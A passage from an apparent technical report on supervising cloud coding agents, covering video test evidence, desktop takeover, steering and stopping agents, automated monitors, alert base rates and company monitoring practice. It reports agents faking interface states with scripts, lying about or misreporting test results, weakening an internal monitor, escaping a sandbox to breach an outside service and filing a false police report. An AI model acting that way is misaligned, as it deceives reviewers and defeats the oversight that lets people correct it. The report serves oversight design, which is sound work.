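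Nelle and Robbins describe these steps after the test and don't mention a second test. If there wasn't one, the video doesn't show that the page works when a user reaches it with the flag in place. The submitted branch also contained newer code from the main branch, which could affect the page, and the agent had to decide which lines to keep when it resolved the conflicts. A recording made earlier would not show problems caused by either.

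The risk in this example is probably small, since the change mostly adds links to a page. Human developers also bypass flags and rebase their branches after testing, but they know which shortcuts they took. A reviewer who watches an agent's video learns about the agent's shortcuts only if the agent reports them or the reviewer checks the transcript.

The gap can grow after the pull request opens, because new commits make the video out of date unless the agent records another. According to Cognition, Devin waits to record its test until CI passes and it has addressed any review comments. This reduces the problem, but a commit pushed after the recording would still make the video out of date.

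Reviewers have some ways to check whether a recording matches the code. Cursor's API gives the time each artifact last changed, which a reviewer can compare with the time of the last push. However, the API's sample response doesn't include the commit the agent was running. GitHub connects its evidence to the code more directly, though the evidence is a log and not a video. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) says that each Copilot commit message links to the logs of the session that produced the commit.

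A team could also tell its agents to finish the branch first, start the software from the final commit, and show that commit's identifier at the beginning of the video. The agent should also show that it has no uncommitted changes, such as a bypassed flag, because these could make the software in the video differ from the commit. These checks would take seconds, and a reviewer could compare the identifier with the one on the pull request.

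### Editing, shortcuts and missed events

Agents choose what to record, and the software often edits the result. Warp says its finished video is "not raw screen capture". The software removes periods when the agent is thinking, idle or waiting for the network, and adds labels for key presses and ripples where the agent clicked. The cuts make the video much quicker to watch, but they can also hide a fault. If a page takes 20 seconds to respond, the reviewer may see it respond almost immediately.

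Warp discards the recording if someone cancels the conversation while the agent is recording. People may well cancel runs that are going wrong, so the surviving recordings are likely to make the agents look somewhat better than they are. Devin's videos compress idle time and zoom in where the agent clicks. Zooming makes small buttons visible but could hide an error message elsewhere on the screen.

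A video can also mislead when the agent operates the software in an unusual way. *Verifying Agentic Development at Scale* (Pesok, 2026) describes a form of "cheating" that Cognition has seen in its work on Devin. Instead of clicking through the interface, a model sometimes runs JavaScript to put the page into the state it is testing. If the "Save" button is broken, for example, a script could call the saving function directly, and the page would display "Saved" although no user could have reached that message. The script would appear in the transcript but might not be visible in the video.

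Screenshots can also miss brief events. Many programs confirm an action with a small message that disappears after a few seconds. Pesok reports that Devin can take its screenshot too early or too late, miss the message, and become confused about whether it appeared. The continuous video may then be more accurate than the agent's conclusion, because it can contain a message that the screenshots missed.

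Early versions of Devin often tested unrelated features, got lost while setting up the software, or missed the behavior the change was supposed to affect. To make these tests more reliable, Cognition now has Devin read the code and write a test plan before it begins. During the test, just before an action, Devin adds a note about the result it expects, then marks the actual result as passed, failed or untested.

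Pesok writes that Devin "will lie less about its findings" when it states its expectation first. He compares this with writing a test before the code. Once the expected result is recorded, a different result is harder to explain away. The reviewer can also compare each stated expectation with what appears on the screen. The "untested" label is especially useful because a video alone doesn't show what the agent skipped. Pesok gives no figures for how much the method helps, and Cognition has an interest in presenting its product as reliable.

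### When the agent's report is wrong

Some errors are easy to detect because the promised evidence doesn't exist. Soon after Cursor released the feature in February 2026, a customer described agents that said they were recording the screen and that processing had finished, but left no recording. The report is in *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a thread on Cursor's forum. A later post there lists other failures, including broken links and summaries that gave only a video's file name. Cursor said at the time that it didn't yet support posting screenshots to GitHub, which explains some of the complaints but not the recordings that were also missing from its own website.

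Another user, Mikil_Foss, found that agents often attached broken video files that they had made with Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers. In *Getting Video Demos out of Cloud Agents*, Mikil_Foss also said that models often claimed not to have the recording tools, even when the prompt named them. Cursor called this a known type of bug and said a fix might take some time.

These errors waste a reviewer's time but are unlikely to deceive anyone for long. An agent's report that a failed test passed is more serious, because the reviewer may have no reason to check it. Pesok's remark about lying suggests that Cognition has seen such reports often enough to change how Devin works. He doesn't say in his post how often they occurred before or after the change. The forum threads don't give a rate either, because people mostly post there when something breaks and nobody counts the successful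 runs.

A useful measurement would start with a random sample of finished runs, including those without a video. An engineer who hadn't seen the agent's report would run the final commit and decide whether the requested change worked. The most important figure would be the share of reported successes that the engineer judged to be failures. The test should also separate changes to a visible interface from changes to permissions, stored data or speed, because a video is likely to help much more with interface changes.

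The same runs could show how well reviewers judge the evidence. One group would see only the agent's video and summary, a second would also read the diff, and a third would use the software themselves. If the first group approved many changes that the others rejected, the videos would be making faulty work look finished. Giving a model the same test with screenshots would show whether a second agent can catch the first agent's mistakes or tends to accept the same misleading images.

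## Remote desktop control and other ways to intervene

A reviewer who doubts an agent's recording can use the software herself. Several products offer remote desktop control, which lets a person view the screen of the agent's machine and use its mouse and keyboard from elsewhere. Other ways of intervening are sometimes better. A short message may be enough to correct a misunderstanding, and if an agent is leaking data, someone should revoke its credentials.

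### How a person takes over the desktop

Remote desktop software sends pictures one way and input the other. Many such programs use the Remote Framebuffer protocol. A framebuffer is the memory that holds the image currently on a screen. Because the protocol works with that image and not with the programs that drew it, it suits any windowing system, as Richardson and Levine explain in *The Remote Framebuffer Protocol* (2011). A takeover has four steps:

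1. The person's viewer asks the agent's machine for a picture of the screen.
2. The machine sends the picture, then sends the parts that change whenever the viewer asks again.
3. The viewer sends every click, mouse movement and key press to the machine, where programs treat them like input from an attached mouse and keyboard.
4. The person gives back control, and the agent continues from whatever state the desktop is now in.

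A slow connection delivers fewer pictures, so a person can miss a message that appears only briefly.

Cursor's *Computer use and desktop sharing* covers Linux machines that customers run themselves. The customer has to turn sharing on. Viewers can then take control by default, but the customer can limit them to watching. They see a desktop made for the agent, separate from the one the machine's owner uses. A filter on the machine accepts or rejects input, and Cursor blocks copying and pasting between the viewer's computer and the agent's. Images of the desktop leave through the worker's existing outgoing connection. They show the company's software and code, so a company that keeps its repository on its own machines should count these images as data that leaves them.

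### What control adds to a diff or a video

A person controlling the agent's desktop remotely can test cases the agent left out. To check Cursor's linter label, she could open a file with one error and see whether the label reads "Found 1 errors". The program is already running with its database and test data, so this takes less time than setting up the branch on her own computer. Nelle and Robbins say she can also edit the code there.

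She can also get the agent past an obstacle. Devin's documentation suggests using its interactive browser to complete CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs) and logins that need a second factor, such as a code from a phone. When she hands back a browser signed in to her account, the agent may be able to do anything the account permits until the session ends. A test account with few permissions would be safer.

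This kind of access predates the current cloud agents. Cognition's *Devin June '24 Product Update* (2024) announced a button that opened the agent's machine in a code editor, where users could change files and run commands.

### Whether the agent pauses and the takeover leaves a record

If the agent keeps working during a takeover, the user and the agent can overwrite each other's changes. Devin's users have to prevent this themselves by making sure Devin is paused before they take over its code editor, according to its documentation. Bytebot, an AI agent that operates a desktop, has a takeover button that interrupts the agent, according to Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*. Bytebot also turns takeover on automatically when a task's status changes to "needs help". Cursor writes that users can hand back control "at any time to let it keep working", which suggests but doesn't guarantee that the agent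 pauses during a takeover.

Records of what the person did are also incomplete. Bytebot claims to learn from everything a person does during a takeover, but it records nothing done in a separate desktop tab, which it recommends for installing programs and signing in to websites. An auditor might well want to know about those actions, because they change what the agent can do later.

Cursor lists seven kinds of event for a run, covering setup, pull requests, artifacts and failed sign-ins to tools. None records when a person takes or returns control. Cursor may record this elsewhere, but the event list alone won't show that a takeover happened. If the agent then commits the person's edits along with its own, the commit will appear to be entirely the agent's work, which inflates counts of agent-written code. A developer can avoid this by committing her edits under her own name before returning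 control.

### From a message to revoked access

The mildest way to intervene is to send the agent a message. Cursor's *Cloud Agents API* allows two kinds: an ordinary follow-up, which starts a new run with the existing conversation and files, and a "steer", which enters a run already in progress. A steer reaches the agent at its "next safe step", or starts the next run if the current one ends first, so an instruction to leave the payments code alone could arrive after the agent has changed it. Cursor's reply to the sender shows whether a running turn accepted the message, but not whether the agent has acted on it. Docker's *API Server* offers the same two options for Docker's agents.

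A review comment is often a slower way to intervene, but it can wake a Cursor agent subscribed to the pull request, even months later. Several comments that arrive close together may wake the agent only once, so it rereads the pull request before it acts. A reviewer can then leave five comments in a row without the agent starting to rewrite the code after the first.

A developer can also correct the code directly by pushing her own commit. Like a follow-up message, this stops Cursor's automatic CI fixes, so she has to request any further ones. She can also turn off the automatic fixes by commenting "@cursor autofix off" on the pull request, or by changing a setting that covers all her agents.

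Stopping the run is more forceful, but what remains afterwards depends on the product. In Cursor's software development kit, a developer can cancel a single run, while the agent lasts across many runs. Sim's *Launch and manage Cursor cloud agents to work on GitHub repositories*, a listing for another company's workflow tool, describes Cursor's stop command as pausing the agent without deleting it. Subscriptions belong to the agent's conversation, not to one run, so a developer who wants the agent to stay stopped should check that nothing will wake it. According to *Stop an agent*, from the coding agent Firebender, stopping a Firebender agent destroys its machine, though a later message creates a new agent on the same branch.

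A stop control can also fail. In *The cloud agent is stuck*, a report on Cursor's forum, a user described two frozen agents whose stop buttons had done nothing for about four hours. One report doesn't show how common the problem is, but it is a reason to have another way to stop an agent.

Revoking access works even if the agent ignores every message. An administrator can remove the agent's access to the repository, change any passwords it received and disable the accounts its tools use. All three steps are necessary, because an agent that can no longer push code may still hold a working database password. Even a short-lived identity token keeps working until it expires. Revocation can't recall data that has already left the machine, and it may interrupt other agents that share its credentials.

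### Ten automatic fixes or one

Cursor attempts at most ten automatic CI fixes per pull request, and only for Teams customers who use GitHub Actions. If each attempt leads to one new test run, the code could go through eleven runs, including the initial one, before Cursor stops.

Stripe allows its coding agents, called Minions, two CI runs before the branch returns to its human operator. CI selects the relevant tests from more than three million. Some failures come with a fix that Stripe's software applies automatically, so the Minion has to fix only the rest. Stripe runs quick checks on the devbox before the branch reaches CI to give the first run a fair chance of passing.

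Stripe's decision not to let engineers steer a Minion during a run applies only to that product. Engineers can also use Cursor and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when they want to supervise more closely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that developers can decide how autonomous an agent should be and need not treat autonomy as an inevitable result of its capability.

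The argument for steering is that correcting an agent early usually takes less work than correcting it later. If an agent misunderstands the request in its second minute, a person who notices can correct it before later steps build on the mistake. Stripe's engineers can't do this with Minions, so they have to correct or discard the whole result.

The argument for Stripe's approach is that developers have limited attention. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. A developer who stopped once an hour to correct each of six agents could lose the whole hour, even at 10 minutes per interruption. Stripe's rule lets her ignore the agents until they finish, and a branch that still fails CI after two rounds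 comes back to her.

After a fixed handover, the developer still has to work out what the agent tried. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents partway through 75 tasks and had other agents take over. Successors given notes or a record of the earlier work needed 20% to 59% fewer steps at the median than those given only the repository. The effect on whether they solved the task was smaller and depended on the model. People may differ from agents, but a developer who inherits a failing branch would probably also benefit from a short account of what the agent tried and which tests still fail.

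The right limit on attempts depends on the type of failure. Ten attempts may be reasonable when each fixes a different, simple error. They are less useful when the agent has misunderstood the task, because CI shows only that a test failed. Neither company has published how often its later attempts succeed, and a team would need that figure to choose between the two limits.

### How developers divide their attention

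Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied what supervision involves over a whole task. They watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw their way of working. The study began from a framework that the engineer Thomas Sheridan developed for automated systems such as aircraft autopilots. In Sheridan's version, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Park and colleagues replaced these with seven stages:

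- Plan: the developer sets the goal, limits and conditions for success. The plan usually serves as the agent's first instruction, so there is no separate teaching step.
- Monitor: she reads the agent's reasoning and watches its changes as it works.
- Wait: she leaves it running and does something else.
- Review: she reads the code, runs tests or tries the feature.
- Teach: she tells the agent what to correct, and it goes back to work.
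- Manual Fix: she makes the correction herself, then reviews the result again.
- Update Assets: she sometimes adds what she has learned to instruction files or other material for later tasks.

Intervention is no longer a separate stage. In the drawings, most corrections come after the Review stage, when the agent has already finished. Developers sometimes send a message while monitoring, and if they see a fundamental problem, they stop the agent and return to planning. They can't do either while they are waiting rather than monitoring. One participant planned other work during this time, and another sometimes watched YouTube.

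The researchers then applied the framework to 102 Reddit threads about coding agents. They found three demands across several stages: keeping the work in line with the developer's intent, ensuring that code does more than merely run, and understanding code that someone else wrote. Developers coped by putting more effort into planning, delegating some supervision to other agents, and turning repeated corrections into written rules or automatic checks. One developer reported "scope drift over long sessions", in which an agent began to build on its own earlier assumptions as it made successive fixes. This is one argument for a low limit on retries.

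In the 30 threads that the researchers coded first, 366 excerpts concerned Review, 73 concerned Monitor and 40 concerned Manual Fix. These counts reflect what people discussed, not how they spent their time, and the researchers had used a model to pick threads rich in such material. The interview participants knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them wait less than usual, and they had seen Sheridan's framework before they drew their own. The study doesn't test which habits produce better code.

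### How often people intervene

Logs from real sessions also suggest that people mostly wait for the agent to finish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. After 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

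The rates were similar when the agent wrote nearly all the code, so these users hadn't stopped checking. But they were at the keyboard, so the figures may not hold for cloud agents that run while the developer is away. The figures also don't include desktop takeovers, and a model, not a person, classified which messages were pushback.

Experience changes how people intervene. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Both figures can rise together because a user who approves each command can refuse it at that point, while one who lets the agent run has to interrupt it.

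People don't necessarily catch more mistakes when they are asked for approval more often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because a plan gives them something to judge. Anthropic also had a research vendor show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it, and the rate was about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

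The testers weren't protecting their own projects, and Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that people tire of confirmation requests but points out that the check missed 11%. The experiment is better evidence against frequent prompts than for relying on the automatic check alone.

Another approach is to interrupt the user only when software flags an action. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, a classifier examines a small share of the agent's actions and blocks around 4% of those. The agent can often find another route, and Cursor reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. This saves users' attention, but they never see a dangerous action that the classifier mistakes for a safe one.

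### When a stop button comes too late

A stop button works only if someone presses it in time. Suppose an agent will do something harmful *t* minutes into a run. The first warning sign appears after *w* minutes, a person takes *r* minutes to notice it and press stop, and the command takes *s* minutes to take effect. The stop prevents the harm only if *w* + *r* + *s* is less than *t*. If the harmful action is itself the first warning sign, *w* equals *t*, and the stop can't prevent the harm however quickly the person responds.

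For short runs, *r* is usually the problem. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten took less than 90 seconds. Cloud runs are often longer, but the same calculation applies. If a developer checks her agents every 30 minutes and a run starts at a random moment, the chance that she looks during a 90-second run is 1.5/30, or 5%. For a 10-minute run, it is about 33%. These are upper limits on the chance of a successful stop, since she would also have to recognise the problem before the damage was done.

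Often nobody is watching even when a session starts. Cognition reports that events now trigger more Devin sessions than people start interactively. An automated session might begin at three in the morning, send data to the wrong address and finish before anyone wakes up. An egress policy that blocks the address would stop the transfer at any hour, and branch protection would at least keep faulty code out of the main branch until morning.

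A stop is more useful when work is long or repeated. A person has a reasonable chance to interrupt a 45-minute test, or to cancel a daily automation after its first bad result. Alerts can help her notice problems sooner. Software can also intervene without her. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent is misbehaving and nudges it to recover.

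## Automated monitoring of many agents at once

A developer can watch two or three agents, but a company that starts thousands of runs a day can't have people watch them all. Software has to read the records of every run and pick out a few for a person to examine. Its usefulness depends heavily on how many of those picks are false alarms.

### What a monitor can read

Cursor gives its agents a diagnostics tool, Cursor Cloud MCP, which lets one agent look up the records of others. The simplest records are lifecycle events, such as a failed setup or a failed attempt to open a pull request. Another event is an MCP tool's failure to sign in, after which the run continues without it. An agent that couldn't reach the issue tracker may therefore finish normally and open a pull request that misses half the ticket's requirements, and the sign-in event would help a reviewer understand why.

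The diagnostics tool also supplies setup logs, the transcript and the size of the diff. Diff size is quick to check, and a 4,000-line change for a new button label warrants review, but a one-line change to a permission check can do more damage than a much longer change elsewhere.

For network activity, the tool provides only the egress policy in force, which shows where an agent could have sent data. To see where the agent actually sent data, a company needs logs from its own network or from a proxy that records each request.

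Cost records can mislead too. LiteLLM's *Cursor Cloud Agents* documents a gateway through which companies can route their requests to Cursor. The gateway logs every request but records its cost as $0.00, on the grounds that Cursor charges by subscription. A spending alert based on those logs would never go off, although Cursor's own spend limit would still apply. Langfuse, which sells software for tracing AI applications, can record token use, run times, shell commands and tool calls from Cursor. These records would be more likely to reveal an agent stuck in a loop.

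### Who can read other people's runs

Transcripts can contain code and secrets, so a monitor that reads all of them has access to much of what the company wants to protect. Cursor's diagnostics tool checks permissions on every request. Team admins can read runs across the team, but only for repositories and environments they can already access, and other members can read only their own runs. The tool is stricter than Cursor's website, where a teammate with access to the repository can open a colleague's run.

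A monitoring agent has the permissions of the user or team it runs for. One started by an ordinary member can examine only that member's runs. Even an admin's monitor can't cover a repository the admin can't open, so a company's most restricted code may get the least monitoring unless someone with access sets up a separate monitor.

The same rule lets an admin's ordinary coding agent fetch colleagues' transcripts, which an attacker might exploit through prompt injection. Admins can turn the diagnostics tool off for the whole team, but that would disable any monitor that uses it. A dedicated account for the monitor would be safer and would also separate its activity from the admin's. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar making a similar point, that an agent with its own identity is easier to audit.

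### Rules, statistics and models that read transcripts

A fixed rule checks a single event or value and returns yes or no. For example, a company could alert its security team whenever an agent changes a file in the payments folder. Such rules are fast, and an engineer can see why one fired, but they typically fail in situations their author didn't foresee.

Cursor offers customers a ready-made automation called *Investigate environment setup failures*. Cursor marks runs whose setup failed, but some runs have no setup status, and a rule that checked only for the failure mark would count those as healthy. The automation's prompt tells the agent to treat them as unknown and read their setup logs.

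A statistical alert compares a measurement, such as duration or token use, across many runs and flags values far outside the usual range. If most runs in a repository take about 20 minutes, it might flag one that takes three hours, though that run may just have had a hard task. An agent that sends one confidential file to a permitted address could look ordinary on every measurement. If a bad instruction file causes every agent to skip the tests, skipping them falls within the usual range, so the alert would not flag it.

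A model that monitors transcripts takes the request, the agent's messages and its tool calls as input, and outputs a judgment with an explanation. It can detect when a series of individually acceptable steps adds up to something the user didn't want. It costs more to run than a rule-based check, and a bad justification may lead it to classify a harmful action as acceptable.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured this failure in an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), an article on the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A single incident doesn't show that monitors should ignore reasoning, which can also reveal an agent's intentions. But a company could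 run its monitor with and without the reasoning and examine cases where the results differ.

### Cloud Doctor and the independence of a monitor

Cursor uses an automation called Cloud Doctor to keep its agents' environment working. As Hogan and Saripalli describe it, Cloud Doctor periodically checks for failures, keeps a record of which errors are probably temporary, and looks for the cause of the rest. If it is confident of a fix, it can open a pull request. It also reads traces, which are step-by-step records of other agents' runs, to find misleading instructions and slow procedures. It corrects the instructions or changes the environment so that the next agent runs into fewer problems.

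Cursor's ready-made automation for customers is more limited. Every hour, an agent groups the latest setup failures by cause and posts a summary in Slack with links to examples. Under its prompt, the agent may not fix anything or open a pull request, and it must cite the log lines, settings and transcript excerpts it relied on so that people can check the diagnosis before they change the environment.

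Neither monitor is very independent of the agents it examines, because both are Cursor agents that rely on Cursor's records. If a monitor also uses the same model as the coding agents, it may misread an error in the same way they did. The hourly agent starts in the environment it is supposed to diagnose, so a fault that prevents every machine from starting could stop it too. As a partial safeguard, its prompt requires a message even when it finds no failures, so an hour without a message is a reason to investigate.

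Cloud Doctor's purpose can also conflict with security. If an install script fails because the egress policy blocks a download, permitting the address would repair the environment but also give every later agent another place to send data. The person responsible for the egress policy should approve that change. Cursor has another automation that approves low-risk pull requests, so a team there would need to make sure that such fixes don't count as low-risk.

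Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios in *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) that oversight breaks down if a monitoring model fails to report problems because it is protecting another model. Agents can also damage a monitor without intending to protect another model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two OpenAI agents did so during coding tasks in October 2026, after they took routine instructions as permission to make the changes. Coding agents therefore shouldn't be able to change the monitor's code or settings without a person's approval.

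The limited independence matters less when Cloud Doctor is used to diagnose broken environments, because after a wrong diagnosis runs keep failing and engineers notice. Nothing similar reveals when a monitor has missed data theft or sabotage, since a missed case looks the same as no incident. To use a system like Cloud Doctor for security, a company would need to add a different model, records from outside the agents' machines, and regular tests with known bad runs.

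### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's coding agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It catches 9 harmful runs, misses 1, and flags about 200 harmless ones. Of the roughly 209 alerts, about 4% are real.

Let *N* be the number of runs, *b* the fraction that are harmful, *d* the fraction of harmful runs that the monitor detects, and *f* the fraction of harmless runs that it flags. Then:

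- number of alerts = *N* × [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]
- share of alerts that are real = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Most alerts are false here because harmless runs are 999 times as common as harmful ones. If only 1 run in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would still produce about 201 alerts, and fewer than 1 in 200 would be real.

If each alert takes 10 minutes to check, 209 alerts take about 35 hours, which is more than a full working day for four people. Those people may also become careless, as Anthropic's paid testers did when they answered many permission requests. The table shows how changes to the monitor would affect their work. In the last two rows, a second check examines the 209 alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones.

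| Monitor | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 209 | 9 | 4% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 210 | 10 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.2% | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.02% | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Second check keeps 5% of false alarms | 18 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Second check keeps 50% of false alarms | 108 | 8.1 | 8% |

Lowering a monitor's false-alarm rate would greatly increase the share of alerts that are real, which even perfect detection would barely change. But making the monitor less sensitive usually lowers its detection rate too, so a company has to measure how many more harmful runs the monitor would miss.

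A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second model reads the same transcript and finds the same innocent command suspicious, many of the false alarms will remain. A network log may resolve an alert by showing that the agent never contacted the address in question. Any second check that looks only at alerts also increases the number of harmful runs missed, in this example from an average of 1 to 1.9 a day.

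If a monitor judges every action separately and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of *k* actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate per action. At a rate of 0.1%, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 9.5% chance of a false alarm. With 10,000 such runs a day, the monitor would flag about 950 of them.

### What AI companies report about their internal agents

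OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company runs its monitors in sequence, from those that use the least compute to those that use the most. The first are activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. A model then reviews the suspicious cases, an agent investigates further, and some cases go through another automated investigation before people respond.

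OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Random checks can reveal failures that the first monitor misses, but slowly. In the example above, the monitor misses one harmful run a day, so a 5% sample of the unflagged runs would include one of these about every 20 days, and the company would have to review about 490 extra runs each day to find it. Internal Codex traffic goes straight to the reviewing model.

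The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system covers all of its internal Codex traffic. However, a person may not learn about every serious finding quickly. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has turned off alerts to human responders for this traffic and that, outside its most advanced training, most alerts operate only during business hours. It also lists false alarms among the alerts' limitations.

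Monitoring systems can also miss traffic they were meant to cover. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's system and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

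Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use is monitored, but Diario TI notes that the company publishes no percentage. Automated monitors read transcripts after the fact. For some traffic, Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample. The incidents in which Claude models accessed outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations were part of this traffic.

Google DeepMind has used an internal prototype to review about one million coding-agent tasks after the fact and refer suspicious cases to people. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that this work helped the company build a live monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark. DeepMind says most flagged events happened because an agent misunderstood something or was too eager to reach the user's goal, not because it had hostile intent. An agent that deletes the wrong data by mistake still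 causes damage, so these events are not false alarms. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

#### How quickly people find out

OpenAI's reviewing model checks Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI plans to check at least every 30 minutes. Until that change, a long turn could run for hours without a check.

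The fastest documented response came during a training run in September 2026, when a model reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An 18-minute response is fast enough to interrupt a long training run, but many coding tasks would finish before then.

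OpenAI also replayed the activity from the July attack on Hugging Face with its newer monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that no one has published an independent validation of this test. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged its monitors for misaligned behavior weren't active in the evaluations where the incident began, so better detection would have made no difference unless the monitors also covered those evaluations.

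One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later. METR's October review found that people at Anthropic examined flagged cases days after they happened. Reviewing cases this late can help prevent a repeat, but it can't stop the original action.

#### Alert counts and monitoring of long runs

The most detailed alert figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026), which describes a system that checks actions before they happen. In an illustrative example from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

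Under manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. The example shows how much human attention the system saves, but not how accurate it is. Someone would have to check samples of the denied and approved actions to estimate how many harmless ones the reviewing agent blocked and how many harmful ones it allowed.

Reviewing actions one at a time works less well for a model that runs for days, because a series of steps that each look acceptable may together cause harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to such a model after it took unwanted actions. OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, then restored limited access. If the user decides it was a false alarm, the model can continue.

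OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt users less often. It says this has not weakened the safeguards, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates from before and after the tuning.

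These monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says models such as GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. Companies may have to rely more on coding agents' tool calls, network logs and submitted code, which will still be available.

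## How to measure the share of code produced without a human author

How much review and monitoring a company needs depends partly on how much of its code comes from agents. Companies often express this as a percentage, but two companies that use agents in the same way can get very different percentages because each decides for itself what to count.

The autonomous share is the fraction of changes in a stated population that a cloud agent produced with no human-written code:

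autonomous share = (changes that a cloud agent produced with no human-written code) / (all changes in the population)

### Three claims that sound alike

Stripe measures the output of its coding agents, called Minions, by counting changes that contain no human-written code. This measure describes only the contents of a change, so a person may still have written the request, reviewed the result and asked for corrections.

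"Opened by an agent" describes who created a pull request, which doesn't establish who wrote the code. Engineers at Stripe open the pull requests for the company's Minions agents, so a change can contain no human-written code even though a person opened it. After a Cursor agent opens a pull request, a developer can also add half the code.

"Written with AI" is a much broader category than code produced without a human author. It can cover a finished feature from a cloud agent or a single line that a developer accepted from autocomplete. Google describes much of its new code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", a phrase quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). Readers can tell from this phrase that engineers approved the code, but not whether they edited it first or guided the agent as it worked.

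Even the strictest claim of no human authorship has unclear cases. If a developer pastes a function into her request and the agent copies it into a file, the commit history will show the agent as its author, and only the transcript would show that a person wrote it.

### One week of 100 merged pull requests

Suppose a company merges 100 pull requests in a week. Some come from dependency bots, which use fixed rules, not a language model, to update the version numbers of outside packages.

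| Who made the change | Pull requests | Lines in each | Total lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agents, with no human edits | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Cloud agents, with later human edits | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| People using agents on their own computers | 30 | 200 | 6,000 |
| People alone | 15 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Dependency bots | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | | 13,100 |

If the cloud agents opened all 50 of their own pull requests, the company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

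| What the company counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited pull requests from cloud agents | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| The same, without dependency bots | 40 / 95 | 42.1% |
| Pull requests that a cloud agent opened | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Pull requests in which any agent took part | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Lines in unedited pull requests from cloud agents | 2,000 / 13,100 | 15.3% |
| Lines in pull requests in which any agent took part | 10,000 / 13,100 | 76.3% |

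The share of lines is much lower than the share of pull requests here because the unedited changes are small. The share of lines could be higher at another company. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that commits made with coding agents in public GitHub projects were larger than commits made by people alone.

### How each choice changes the result

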